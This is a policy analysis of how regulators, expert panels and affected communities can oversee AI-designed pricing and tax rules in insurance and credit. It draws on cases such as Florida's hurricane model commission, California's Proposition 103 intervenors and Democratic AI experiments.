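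The EU's AI Act adds duties, including technical documentation and human oversight, for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud, and AI that assesses risk and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Motor and home insurance are not on the list. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that an amendment postponing them took effect six days earlier. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* (2026) reports that they will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as credit-scoring software, from 2 December 2027.

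Washington State has moved sooner on insurance. Since 1 May 2026, insurers have had to state in every new rate or policy-form filing whether they used AI to prepare or support it. If they did, they must name the system and briefly describe its impact, according to AAIS's *Washington State Issues Notification of New AI Filing Questions* (2026). The question covers AI built into a supplier's software, but the answer does not change the standards for reviewing the filing, as RegEd's *Insurance Regulatory Roundup* explains. Officials therefore learn which filings involved AI but gain no new grounds for refusing a rate. From March 2027, home and motor insurers must also give customers up to three main reasons for a higher premium at renewal, according to PIA West's *Washington Insurers Must Explain Premium Hikes Under Expanded Transparency Rule* (2026).

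None of these duties covers an AI that designs the rules. The American credit rules apply to lenders, and Washington's questions go to the firms that submit filings, not to the commissioner who writes regulations. The European right to an explanation applies only to decisions about a particular person, and a planner that sets tax rates for insurers makes no such decision. It also falls outside the AI Act's entries on credit and insurance because it does not assess any individual's risk.

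The closest precedent O'Shaughnessy describes is an Idaho law that requires transparency about the model and data behind software that assesses defendants before trial. That software also judges individuals, but it is a tool of the state. Ordinary administrative law requires some disclosure too. US federal agencies must explain new regulations, and courts generally expect them to reveal the technical studies they relied on. Those studies would probably include a simulation that produced a tax schedule, but probably not a chatbot's drafting of the wording. Agencies do not acknowledge using chatbots to draft particular rules. Washington's commissioner could easily disclose such use by answering the state's own questions about every regulation the office proposes.

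### Trade secrets and gaming

Dun & Bradstreet argued that a trade secret excused it from telling the Austrian customer more. Austrian law supported this argument with a general exception for business secrets, but the European Court of Justice found the exception incompatible with EU law, according to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. A firm that claims secrecy must now show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the firm's interest against the customer's.

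That compromise works less well for a public rule. If an agency bought its planner from a supplier, sending the secret to the agency would add no independent check, so a court or an outside auditor would have to see it. The case for secrecy is also weaker, because everyone in the market must live under the rule and the supplier could be paid for disclosure. A state can write paid disclosure into the contract before it buys the system, when its bargaining position is best.

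Secrecy does not always stop an audit. The platform that Coots and colleagues studied withheld its risk score but supplied the variables behind it and the repayment records. The researchers measured profits directly and built a substitute model to look for the cause. Because they could not examine the actual score, their account of the cause is less certain than their finding about profits.

Gaming is a more serious problem. Insurers in Medicare learned to exploit a public formula, and firms could do the same with the published thresholds of a fairness tax. But a tax authority cannot keep its rates secret from the firms that pay them, so the designers of the tax have to remove the loopholes.

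A regulator can still keep its test cases private, and Gillis suggests withholding the set of hypothetical borrowers from lenders. A lender could then prepare only by pricing fairly in general, provided that the regulator changed the cases often enough. Some responses to disclosure are also welcome. For example, a driver who learns that speeding raises the premium may slow down, which makes the roads safer.

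### How to find out whether disclosure changes prices

Washington's renewal notices offer a good chance to measure the effect of giving reasons. Researchers could follow insurers that also operate in Oregon and compare premiums relative to claims in both states before and after March 2027. If premiums for similar risks fell only in Washington, or the gap between richer and poorer areas narrowed there, disclosure would be a plausible cause. A bad wildfire season in one state could distort the comparison, so it would need several years of data.

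A randomised trial would separate the customers' response from the insurers'. Before the duty began, insurers could send reasons to a randomly chosen half of their renewing customers. More switching or haggling in that half would show that customers were using the information. The trial could not show whether insurers had dropped factors they were embarrassed to disclose, because an insurer normally uses one pricing model for all its customers. Detecting that would require the comparison between states.

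A cheaper experiment could test disclosures for AI-designed rules before any law requires them. The fairness tax has a known fault: its welfare measure ranks a cartel highest. Researchers could show the tax to legislative staff who had never heard of it. Some would see only the 20 rates, some would also see the formula, and others would see both plus the results by group. The share of staff in each condition who found the fault within a day would show which disclosures help. If most of the staff who saw the formula missed the fault, publishing an objective would be much weaker protection than its supporters suppose.

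## Whether expert and human oversight catches bad rules

An expert reviewer might still catch the fault in a published formula if legislative staff missed it. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as the default safeguard in American policy on public-sector AI, from the White House's national framework to new state bills, but doubts that it works as intended. A good deal of evidence supports that doubt, though some of it also suggests what reviewers need in order to do better.

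### People who check software often follow it

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The policies rely on people being able to do this well, and Green concludes that people mostly cannot. He also thinks the policies do harm by making flawed tools look legitimate. An agency can defend a bad system by pointing to the official who approves its decisions, and can blame the same official when something goes wrong.

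Professional experience helps people catch an AI's mistakes, but not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, making them correct for the first ten scans and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

| Radiologists | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
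|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Training people to use AI does not remove the problem either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all taken a course on AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases, with optional advice from a language model. Doctors offered sound advice scored 85% on average, while those offered advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73%.

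Reviewers can also add unfairness. In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) had 554 online workers predict whether defendants would reoffend or miss court. The workers were less accurate than the software even when they could see its predictions, and those predictions raised their estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones.

Other research is more encouraging. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task to begin with, although on average the combination did worse than the better of the two. A natural experiment in Pennsylvania fits that pattern. A technical fault gave child-welfare staff some wrong risk scores, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong.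 The staff could check the score against other information about the family.

An official who looks at 20 plausible tax rates has no independent estimate of what they should be. But the experiments tested individuals making quick decisions, while a regulator can give a team of experts several months to examine one rule.

Experts may catch a bad rule but lack the power to stop it. This happened with Robodebt, a scheme the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover supposed overpayments of benefits. The scheme took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Somebody who earned A$26,000 in six months and then lived on benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even when they had no work. Lawyers in the responsible department warned in late 2014 that this method might not comply with the law, but the government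 went ahead and wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

### Florida's hurricane commission

The strongest working example of expert review in insurance comes from Florida. A severe hurricane may strike a given county only once in several decades, so past claims are a poor guide to the right premium for a home there. Insurers instead use computer models that simulate thousands of storms. Private companies own most of these models and keep their workings secret.

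In 1995, Florida's legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology to decide which models are reliable enough to support a rate filing. Seven of its twelve seats are for three actuaries, including one from the insurance industry, and four academics, who specialise in insurance finance, statistics, computer systems and meteorology. The other five are for a structural engineer, the state's insurance consumer advocate, and officials from the state hurricane fund, the state-backed insurer and the emergency management division.

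The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) sets out how a review works.

1. The company submits written evidence that its model meets each of 38 published standards. They cover the weather science, the statistics, the damage that wind does to buildings, the actuarial calculations and the software.
2. The Commission lists gaps in the evidence and questions about the model at a public meeting.
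3. A separate team of hired experts visits the company. They inspect the data and code, and watch the model run live so that the company cannot adjust it beforehand to produce convenient results.
4. The company explains its trade secrets to the Commission in a closed meeting. Staff record the meeting, and the company collects its papers and everybody's notes at the end.
5. The members vote in public, by roll call. A model that fails one standard fails the review.

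This goes far beyond reading a supplier's summary, and it shows that a state can examine secret software thoroughly without publishing it. The experts test the model themselves, which gives them the independent information that the official with 20 tax rates lacks. Under Public.Law's *Fla. Stat. 627.0628*, the Commission's findings are not final agency action, so Florida's insurance regulator still decides on the rates.

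It is hard to judge how many bad models this process has stopped. The Commission's report lists nine organisations whose models it has accepted since 1996, but that list doesn't show what faults reviewers found. The process also encourages repair over rejection, since a company can correct a problem during the visit, request a second visit, or withdraw before the vote. The visiting team must note each standard on which it had to work through a problem, so a researcher could count these notes in its reports. That count would be better evidence of the Commission's value than the number of models it has formally refused.

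The Commission also judges models narrowly. It defines an accurate model as one that meets its standards, which is nearly circular. Weinkle and Pielke (2017), in *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models*, argue that science cannot supply a single true measure of hurricane risk, and that modellers choose between conflicting theories partly by preference. None of the 38 standards concerns affordability, so a model could meet them all and still support premiums that leave the poorer half of the valley without cover. Reviewers of an AI-designed pricing rule would need a broader mandate.

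### Five empty seats

The Commission's most serious weakness is in how its members are appointed, rather than in its methods. Florida's Chief Financial Officer, an elected official, appoints the industry actuary and the four academics, and their terms end when the officer's does. In January 2025, the statistics expert still chaired the Commission. Florida then went several months without a Chief Financial Officer. By June, the state had deemed five members ineligible to serve, according to The Florida Channel's *6/11/25 Capitol Update Extended* (2025).

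A new officer was in post by November 2025, but the Commission's member list for 25 August 2026 still showed all five seats as vacant. The seven remaining members were exactly enough for a quorum, so a single absence would have halted official business. The Commission adopted its current standards in October 2025, including one on the use of AI and another on software written with AI. It probably had no statistician or computer scientist among its members at the time, although the visiting team has both.

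Something similar happened in January 2011, when the Commission cancelled a meeting because a newly elected Chief Financial Officer had not yet filled his five seats, according to the law firm Colodny Fass. The next regular term for that office begins in January 2027, the same month the Commission is due to start reviewing models under the new standards. A state that wants experts to review AI-designed rules should give the experts fixed terms that overlap elections, and bar the panel from approving anything while it lacks an expert in a required discipline.

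### What other insurance regulators are building

State regulators write common standards through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which has spent 2026 testing a set of questions about insurers' AI. According to Shadow AI Watch, the questions come in four exhibits: A covers how much AI the insurer uses, B how it manages the risks, C how its high-risk systems work, and D what data those systems rely on.

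When regulators met in December 2025, insurers' trade groups heavily criticised the NAIC's AI evaluation pilot, as Hilton reported in *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*. Mondaq's *What to do if you receive a NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool* warns that a firm's answers in the pilot could influence what examiners look at later. The pilot was due to start in March with ten insurers. Rodriguez (2026), in *NAIC targets March launch for AI evaluation pilot*, expected at least nine states to take part, and Mills (2026), in *NAIC AI Systems Tool Enters 12-State Pilot in 2026*, puts the final number at twelve.

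By August the NAIC had renamed the tool the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, according to its *Meeting Summary Report* (2026). Some states had used it in scheduled examinations and others as a one-off questionnaire. *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance*, from PYMNTS, reports that the pilot would run through September and that regulators would take public comment on two more drafts before considering a final version at their autumn meeting. The NAIC's summer minutes (2026) list the planned changes, including tighter definitions and a clearer statement of which systems matter enough to report.

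The supplement should help examiners find risky systems. But its questions are mostly about an insurer's documents and procedures, which can be good even when a system's objective is bad. The planner behind the fairness tax would do well on many of the questions because its purpose, data and training method are all on record, even though its welfare measure favours a cartel.

In September 2023, Colorado's insurance division published draft rules to test the results of life insurers' decisions directly. Insurers that use external data would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates between racial groups after allowing for permitted factors such as age. If the rates differed by 5 percentage points or more, the insurer would have to look for the variables responsible. A similar test would apply to premiums, with a threshold of 5%. The state has since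 extended its separate rules on managing AI from life insurance to motor and health insurance.

The great advantage of a numerical trigger over a reviewer's judgement is that it can start an investigation without anyone first becoming suspicious. But it detects only what it measures. An insurer with a gap of 4.9 points would have no duty to look further, and a test of approvals would miss people who were discouraged from applying.

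### Which expert would catch which error

No single profession would find everything wrong with the learned credit tax.

| Reviewer | What they would check | What they would find |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer economist | How many people have no loan | 45 more in every 1,000 than without a tax |
| Competition lawyer | Whether lenders earned more before tax | They probably did, while lending to fewer people |
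| Actuary | What it costs to serve each income group | An assumed fivefold difference that drives the prices |
| Computer scientist | Whether the rates survive a change in the training set-up | A penalty ten times weaker than in insurance |

The economist has the easiest job, because the researchers report the opt-out rate in their results. The competition lawyer would have to do some arithmetic. Lenders' profit after tax was 0.622 under the learned tax and 0.630 with no tax. If lenders paid more than about 1.3% of their pre-tax profit in tax, they earned more before tax than they did with no tax. A regulator would then want to know how they earned more with fewer borrowers, and higher margins are the most obvious explanation.

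The actuary's question is more fundamental because it concerns the size of the problem the tax is meant to solve. The first lender would charge low-income borrowers about 2.6 because the researchers assume that each costs it 2.05 to serve. If the true cost were 1.50, the price would be about 2.0. Part of the gap in access would then disappear without any tax, and the planner would have learned its tax rates from a model that overstated the gap. Real repayment records could establish the true cost.

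The computer scientist would retrain the planner with the penalty from the insurance market, or with no penalty, and see whether the rates and opt-outs changed. If they changed a lot, the schedule would depend more on a setting the researchers chose than on anything about credit.

These experts could also judge the same fact differently. Thibodeau and colleagues noticed the "tacit cooperation" among firms and counted it as a benefit. A panel that took one majority vote on the whole tax might accept that view over the competition lawyer's objection. Florida's Commission reduces this risk by voting separately on each of its six groups of standards, and on a single standard if a member asks. But every member takes part in every vote, so colleagues from other fields can still outvote a specialist. A better arrangement would let the specialists in any one field demand a published answer to their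 objection before the vote.

### Safeguards that do not depend on vigilance

Even good reviewers miss problems, so the review procedure matters as much as their qualifications. The evidence is stronger for some of the usual safeguards than for others.

Strong evidence supports independent replication. In *Is Economics Research Replicable?*, Chang and Li (2015) used the original data and code to try to reproduce the main results of 67 papers that had passed expert review at respected journals. They succeeded with 22 of the 67 without contacting the original researchers, and with 29 of 59 when they got help. An agency that plans to adopt a simulated rule should therefore pay a second team to rebuild the simulation from its written description, and should not adopt the rule if the team gets different rates.

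A trial before adoption catches a different kind of mistake, because real firms respond in ways the designers did not expect. The NAIC's pilot is modest evidence for this, since problems with definitions came up once states began using the questions.

Making somebody personally responsible also seems to help. In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that people in a simulated cockpit made fewer errors with an automated aid when they knew they would have to justify their accuracy. Florida applies the same idea by requiring experts in each field to sign a certificate for the model. But an official who has responsibility without authority becomes the scapegoat that Green describes. Officials asked to sign an AI-designed rule must be able to refuse, and the reasons for overruling a refusal should be public. These safeguards might have exposed Robodebt before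 the first letter went out.

Expiry dates force a review of a rule but seldom end it. The US programme that backs terrorism insurance was due to lapse in 2005, and Congress had renewed it four times by 2019. The deadline did some good, because Congress used those renewals to make insurers bear more of the losses. In Florida, acceptance of a company's model under the 2025 standards ends on 1 November 2029, and the company must then show that the model meets newer standards. A learned rule could lapse in the same way and be replaced by a simple rule such as the linear tax schedule, so that a legislature would never have to renew a bad rule just to avoid having none.

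The power to suspend works best when it is automatic. In Florida, if a company discovers that the model its clients use differs from the one the Commission accepted, and the two models' expected losses differ by more than 1% in any postcode, acceptance stops at once. The company then has 60 days to correct the model or lose acceptance altogether, so delay hurts the company. In Wisconsin, by contrast, a title insurance filing stayed in force for seven years while the state waited for information.

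### Matching the safeguard to the delegation

When AI only checks filings, the main danger is that officials stop examining them carefully. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for a particular kind of object. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Bad filings are probably rare too. A department could add invented filings with known faults to the queue, measure how many its staff and software catch, and have people examine a random sample of the filings that the software passed.

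When AI drafts a rule for people to adopt, the agency should name the official responsible for the text and ask that person to defend each provision without using the AI. Reviewers should also write down what they think the rule needs before they see the draft, unlike the radiologists, who saw the suggestion first.

When AI chooses the numbers in a rule, the full set of safeguards is needed: a second team's replication, written findings from each discipline, a trial and an expiry date. These safeguards take time. Florida's current round began with a November 2026 deadline and will end with votes between May and July 2027. That delay is acceptable for a rule that changes once every few years.

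Reviewers cannot keep up with a rule that changes every month. They could approve the planner, its objective and its outer limits, but the numbers would have changed about eight times before a review on Florida's timetable was complete. Regulators would have to rely mainly on automatic suspension, which is hard to design. Suppose the town's officials suspend the system whenever more than five households lose cover in a month. If four households lost cover every month, the system would never be suspended, and after a year 48 would have none. The officials would need a second limit on the total number since they approved the system. Florida avoids this problem by forbidding insurers to modify an accepted model. Until somebody shows that suspension works as well in practice, a regulator would do better to freeze the numbers between reviews too.

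## Whether affected communities can change the outcome

If a regulator freezes a rule's numbers between reviews, the people subject to the rule have time to notice how it affects them, but this helps only if they can get the rule changed.

The main argument for giving affected communities a say is that choosing the rule's objective is a value judgement. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) point out that people who agree on a principle such as fairness still disagree about the measures, thresholds and trade-offs that put it into practice. When the valley's expected claims rise to $900 a household, somebody in the town has to lose cover, and an actuary has no special authority to decide who.

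Affected communities also know things that the data leave out. A household that gave up its insurance because nobody answered the phone appears in the insurer's records only as a customer who left. Lee and colleagues cite software that Boston commissioned to set school start times. It was meant to reduce racial disparities, but its designers had overlooked constraints that mattered to families, and the city dropped it after families protested. In the Dutch benefits scandal, the parents and their lawyer, Eva González Pérez, exposed the wrongful demands with help from journalists and two members of parliament. This took years because they had no power to make the tax authority act on what they knew.

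### California's paid challengers

California gives outsiders more power over insurance prices than most places do. Proposition 103, which voters passed in 1988, requires insurers to get the state insurance commissioner's approval before they change motor, home and most other property and casualty rates. It also lets consumer groups join a rate case as intervenors, with their own lawyers and actuaries.

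1. An insurer files for a new rate, and the department notifies the public.
2. Anyone may ask for a hearing within 45 days. If the insurer wants more than 7% extra on home or motor insurance, the commissioner must grant the request. Below that, the commissioner can refuse.
3. The intervenor examines the filing, asks for missing data and negotiates with the insurer and the department. Most cases settle at this stage.
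4. If the parties do not settle, an administrative law judge hears the evidence and proposes a decision, which the commissioner can accept, change or reject. The losing side can go to court.
5. An intervenor that made a "substantial contribution" can recover its costs and lawyers' fees. The insurer pays and may pass the cost on to policyholders, as InsureReinsure's *California intervenor reforms move to final review* (2026) explains.

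The proposition also lets people challenge the commissioner's actions and recover the cost of contributing to a regulation. If California adopted a fairness tax for home insurers under this law, a consumer group could hire an economist to rerun the planner with a different objective and then claim back the economist's fee.

Intervenors received more than $14.4 million between 2013 and 2026, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Commissioner Lara's landmark transparency and accountability reforms now in effect* (2026). The savings are harder to establish. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group whose founder wrote the proposition, says $2.6 billion was saved in past cases that a new procedure would have kept it from challenging. The department credits its own staff with saving Californians $6.6 billion in premiums from 2019 to 2025. The two totals may overlap, since both sides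 can take credit for the same reduction.

Savings are generally calculated by multiplying the difference between the rate an insurer requested and the rate it got by the premiums affected. Farmers Insurance asked for 6.9% more on home insurance in 2026 and got about 1.5%, which counts as a saving of about $108 on a $2,000 premium. But if an insurer that needs 5% asks for 10% and gets 5%, the difference counts as a saving even though customers pay what they would have paid anyway. The Farmers case also had no intervenor costs, so the department's staff can reduce a request without paid help.

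Even so, paying the intervenors looks cheap. If they caused just 1% of the $2.6 billion, that would be $26 million, well above what they have received since 2013, although the two figures may cover different periods. The calculation also leaves out increases that insurers decide not to request. Like many Californian insurers, Farmers asked for just under 7%, the level at which a consumer can insist on a hearing. This threshold probably restrains some increases before anybody intervenes, though an insurer can split one large increase into several small ones.

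Intervenors do not oppose every increase. Consumer Watchdog joined a settlement with State Farm and the department that raised home premiums by 17% on average. The department used the case to argue for stricter rules on fees, because State Farm's customers may have to pay for Consumer Watchdog's work on top of the increase. But an intervenor can save customers money by reducing a justified increase. An intervenor that blocked all increases would soon leave homeowners with fewer insurers to choose from.

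### Delay, and the new rules of 2026

Insurers complain that intervenors slow down rate reviews. An insurer with $1.2 billion in annual premiums that is entitled to a 10% increase forgoes up to $10 million for each month it waits. Homeowners also suffer if the insurer stops selling policies while it waits. The department receives hundreds of rate requests a year and has at times struggled to prevent a large backlog, according to United Policyholders' *California implements plan to speed up reviews of insurance price increases*. Intervenors are only one possible cause, and the department blames some of the delay on incomplete filings by insurers.

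In September 2025, the commissioner, Ricardo Lara, proposed changes that he said would protect consumers from "hidden fees" and prevent unnecessary delays. Consumer Watchdog (2025) objected that the draft would no longer guarantee payment to intervenors who made a substantial contribution, and that payment would instead depend on the outcome and the commissioner's discretion. The objection is serious because a group that cannot predict whether it will be paid may be unable to hire an actuary. In June 2026, Consumer Watchdog (2026) announced that Lara had withdrawn the proposal and would have to redo it. A new regulation was in force by August. Intervenors that want payment may now have to disclose their funding sources and possible conflicts of interest, which seems fair for groups that claim to speak for the public.

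In October, the state added a voluntary review before insurers formally file. According to Insurance Journal's *California Adds Voluntary Review Before Insurers File Rate Applications* (2026), the department analyses the insurer's figures and may publish the range of rates it considers justified, the problems it found and the savings it expects. If the department's figure is lower than the insurer's, the insurer can accept it or send more evidence. Intervenors can still seek payment for taking part in rate proceedings.

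Consumer Watchdog's *Insurance Commissioner Silences Public Input on Rising Insurance Rates* (2026) nevertheless argues that the new route effectively ends the public's ability to take part. Its $2.6 billion figure comes from this dispute, in which the group has a financial interest because it earns intervenor fees. The concern is still plausible. By the time a formal filing appears, the department and the insurer may already have agreed on a number. An intervenor would then have to argue against both, and would find it harder to show that it had contributed anything. But the public gets to see the department's first analysis, which would help challengers if they still had a real chance to use it. The number of hearing requests and changed rates over the next two years should show which effect is stronger.

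Formal rights also depend on officials respecting them. Kristin Rosi, the department's former chief administrative law judge, is suing Lara and his former special counsel. She alleges that senior officials approved rate increases through procedures with no basis in law and retaliated when she refused to change her rulings (Sumagaysay, 2026, *Fired judge's lawsuit alleges California was illegally approving insurance rate hikes*). Her lawyer says officials told her not to hold hearings. The department has declined to comment, and no court has ruled on the claims.

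Customers who miss the chance to challenge a rate may have no other remedy. The California Supreme Court has agreed to decide whether they can sue over overcharges in approved rates (Rosenfield, 2026, *California Supreme Court to Decide Whether Insurers Can Hide Illegal Overcharges*).

### A seat without a vote

The NAIC gives consumers a weaker role. It pays the travel expenses of some consumer representatives, who attend its meetings, comment on drafts and present research, but only the commissioners vote. A representative who thinks the questions about insurers' AI are too soft can object, but cannot demand a hearing or make anyone else pay for an actuary. Insurers' trade groups have no vote either, but they can afford to send specialists to every working group.

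Colorado's 2021 law on insurers' data and algorithms requires the commissioner to consult insurers, agents and consumer representatives before adopting rules for each type of insurance. This involves consumers earlier than California's rate cases do, while the state is still deciding what to test. For example, they could argue that a gap of 5 percentage points in approvals is too large to ignore. The commissioner still decides, and it is hard to trace a threshold to any one comment. California's rate cases provide better evidence of consumers' influence, because each one records the requested rate, the final rate and who argued for what.

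### Training a rule on votes

People could help to train a rule instead of commenting on it once it is finished. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had an AI design a rule for sharing money and rewarded the AI when its rule won votes.

The researchers used a game for four players. Each round, one player received 10 coins, and the other three all received the same amount, from 2 to 10 coins. Each player chose how many coins to put into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule determined each player's share. The researchers first trained neural networks to imitate thousands of earlier players, including how they voted. The AI then tried out rules on these simulated players and learned which rules they preferred. New human players then played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, and voted on which to play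 again for money.

| Rival rule | Votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Equal shares for everyone | 66.2% |
| Each player gets back 1.6 times their own contribution | 60.8% |
| Shares depend on the fraction of their coins each player gave | 54.5% |
| A rule trained on purely self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| Decisions by trained human referees | 62.4% |

The third rival was the strongest, but it gave rich players a reason to stop contributing, which was the problem the AI had to solve. If one player has 10 coins, the other three have 2 each, and everyone gives half, the fund grows from 8 coins to 12.8 and each player receives 3.2. The rich player ends the round with 8.2 coins but would have had 10 by giving nothing. If that player stops giving, the others' payouts fall by half. The AI's rule also took account of how much each player could afford, but it returned almost nothing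 to anyone who gave less than about half their coins. When starting amounts were most unequal, the AI's rule received 47.4% of the votes against this rival, a statistical tie.

The fourth rival, the most relevant to price regulation, favoured the poorer players so heavily that the rich one stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less. A planner trained to please simulated people can therefore fail if they are unrealistic. The simulated customers in MarketSim follow a simple formula, and nobody has checked whether real customers would like the resulting tax.

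The human referees were 61 former players who practised for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. They rewarded poorer players too little for giving generously. The AI's win over them is impressive, but they were not experienced legislators. Koster and colleagues reject "AI government" and want elected people to decide which policies to put into effect.

Insurance rules would also be harder to vote on. The players felt the effects of each rule within minutes, while a homeowner may not make a claim for 20 years. People could vote for a low premium long before anyone learned that the insurer disputed every claim.

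### Letting people build the objective

Lee and colleagues let people state their priorities directly. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a charity whose volunteers drive donated food to organisations that need it. The charity had to decide how far to send a volunteer to reach a poorer area. Twenty-three donors, recipients, volunteers and staff each built a model of how they would choose. For every donation, the models rank the possible recipients, and the software combines the rankings by the Borda rule, which gives more points for a higher place. Staff see the recommendations with an explanation and make the decision.

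When tested on past donations, the software distributed food more equally than the human dispatchers had and was no less efficient. Participants considered it fair and trusted it. Building the models also exposed inconsistencies in how the charity's managers made decisions. This is promising for a small organisation whose members broadly share a purpose, but insurers and their customers have more reason to fight over the result. A test on past donations also cannot show how people would behave if they could gain by misstating their priorities.

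Later work has addressed some of these problems. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Democratic AI that starts with a random rule, asks people to vote, retrains on the results and repeats, so the researchers no longer needed to guess which rivals to train against. After about seven rounds, its rule was more popular than strong human-designed rules. But Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know their votes will train the system may vote strategically, and that votes leave out deliberation and representative leadership. They do not consider such designs ready for real policy.

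Two experiments from 2026 use language models to try to bring deliberation back. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026), 814 Americans tried three ways of turning their views into a policy on AI safety. In one, the participant debated with four AI agents, each playing an assigned character. In another, an AI interviewed the participant and wrote the policy from that interview and four mock interviews with such characters. An agency could run these methods cheaply for thousands of people, but four of the five viewpoints in each group came from invented characters. For a pricing rule, it would matter a great deal who wrote the character of the uninsured valley household.

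*AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) tests whether people will accept a decision they oppose. Participants voted on proposals such as a $30 minimum wage, and some explored other people's experiences of the issue. Everyone then saw a simulated decision go against them and reported how much they trusted it and how willing they were to abide by it. Democracies need losers to accept results, but these participants could not change the outcome. A method that did well in this test could therefore also help an agency win consent for a rule it had already chosen.

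### Consultation as cover

The danger that officials will consult people and then ignore them is much older than AI. In 1969, the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein arranged forms of citizen participation on a ladder, with manipulation at the bottom, consultation in the middle, and partnership, delegated power and citizen control at the top. *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warns against "participation-washing". It describes cities that require workshops before approving a building project, where experts can listen to residents and then ignore them. An insurance department could likewise hold a public meeting about its planner, ignore what people said, and cite the attendance figures as evidence of consultation if anyone later sued.

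Participation does not guarantee any benefit to the participants. American companies adopted participatory design in the 1970s and 1980s to make better office products, and *Power to the People?* (2022) notes that this was very unlikely to empower the people who helped. Sloane and colleagues want long-term partnerships with a budget. A legal right to participate is a more reliable answer for regulators, because Californian insurers have to deal with an intervenor whether or not they value its advice.

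Another objection is that the people who speak for consumers may not represent them. Consumers did not elect Consumer Watchdog, and the 23 people in the food study were not a random sample. This matters much more when a group chooses an objective than when it challenges a rate, because evidence about a rate is right or wrong regardless of who pays for it. Tacchetti and colleagues mention selection by lot, which could work here if the draw included people without insurance, who are missing from lists of policyholders.

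Technical difficulty is a weaker objection to community involvement than it looks. Few households or insurance executives can check a filing themselves, but both can rely on actuaries if somebody pays for them. Designers can also make the rule simpler. Koster and colleagues gave their AI no memory so that its rule depended only on the current round and people could describe it in words.

### When the majority votes against the minority

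The hardest problem is that people who are priced out are often outnumbered. The poorer players in Democratic AI had three of the four votes, but low-income consumers in MarketSim are 28% of the population.

In the town, the result depends on who can vote. Suppose the choice is between risk-based prices of $400 and $800 and more equal prices of $500 and $700. If every household votes for its own lower price, the vote is tied at 100 to 100. But if the town already has risk-based prices and only policyholders can vote, the hill households win by 100 to 50, because the 50 households that have been priced out can't vote.

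Simulated voters have behaved in much the same way. When Karten and colleagues let the workers in the LLM Economist elect a tax planner every year, majorities sometimes exploited the minority. In one experiment with 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare rose and fell with each new tax schedule. Insurers and households could hardly plan around rules that changed that often.

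A different voting method can help minorities influence the outcome. Suppose 60 of 100 people rank rule A first, B second and C last, while the other 40 rank B first, C second and A last. A majority vote picks A. The Borda rule, which gives two points for first place, one for second and none for last, gives A 120 points and B 140, so B wins. The Borda rule favours options that most people find acceptable, but it does not guarantee the minority anything. Koster and colleagues suggest building protection for minorities into the AI's goal, much as constitutions protect them in law. For insurance prices, the goal could require that at least a set share of each group can afford cover.

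No voting method can select an option that is missing from the ballot. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* uses the example of software that assigns pupils to schools to argue that collecting individual preferences may hold back progress towards distributive justice. The town's ballot has the same flaw, because voters can only choose between two sets of prices and can't ask for vouchers for the poorer valley households.

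### Where participation could bind

People could have binding power at four points in the life of an AI-designed pricing rule.

| Decision | What people could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The objective | Choose among outcomes the AI has found achievable, and add options | The majority may sacrifice the minority |
| The variables | Veto one, such as occupation | Proxies may replace it |
| A review | Force one by petition or when prices rise past a threshold | Firms may stay just below the threshold |
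| One household's price | Appeal and get compensation | It corrects one price and leaves the rule alone |

Power to set the objective would be the most valuable for affected communities, because the other decisions follow from it, but the evidence for it comes from games and one charity. A veto over variables would be easier to use. In September 2026, California's commissioner proposed ending the use of marital status in motor rates (California Department of Insurance, *2026 Press Releases*, 2026). Drivers could make that kind of choice themselves without understanding a pricing model, though they should first see who would pay more.

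The right to force a review has the longest record. A state could copy California's hearing right and fee awards and apply them to the planner as well as to the prices. To stop firms from splitting up increases to avoid review, it could count all increases over two years together. It could also let households without cover trigger a review, since a threshold based on premiums would miss people who no longer pay premiums.

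Appeals come after the damage is done, but they can reveal a fault that nobody thought to measure, as long as the state counts them. If 20 valley households won separate appeals over the same disputed claims, and each got a cheque and a private letter, the planner would keep the same rule. A law could instead require the regulator to reopen the rule after a set number of successful appeals and to publish what the households had in common.
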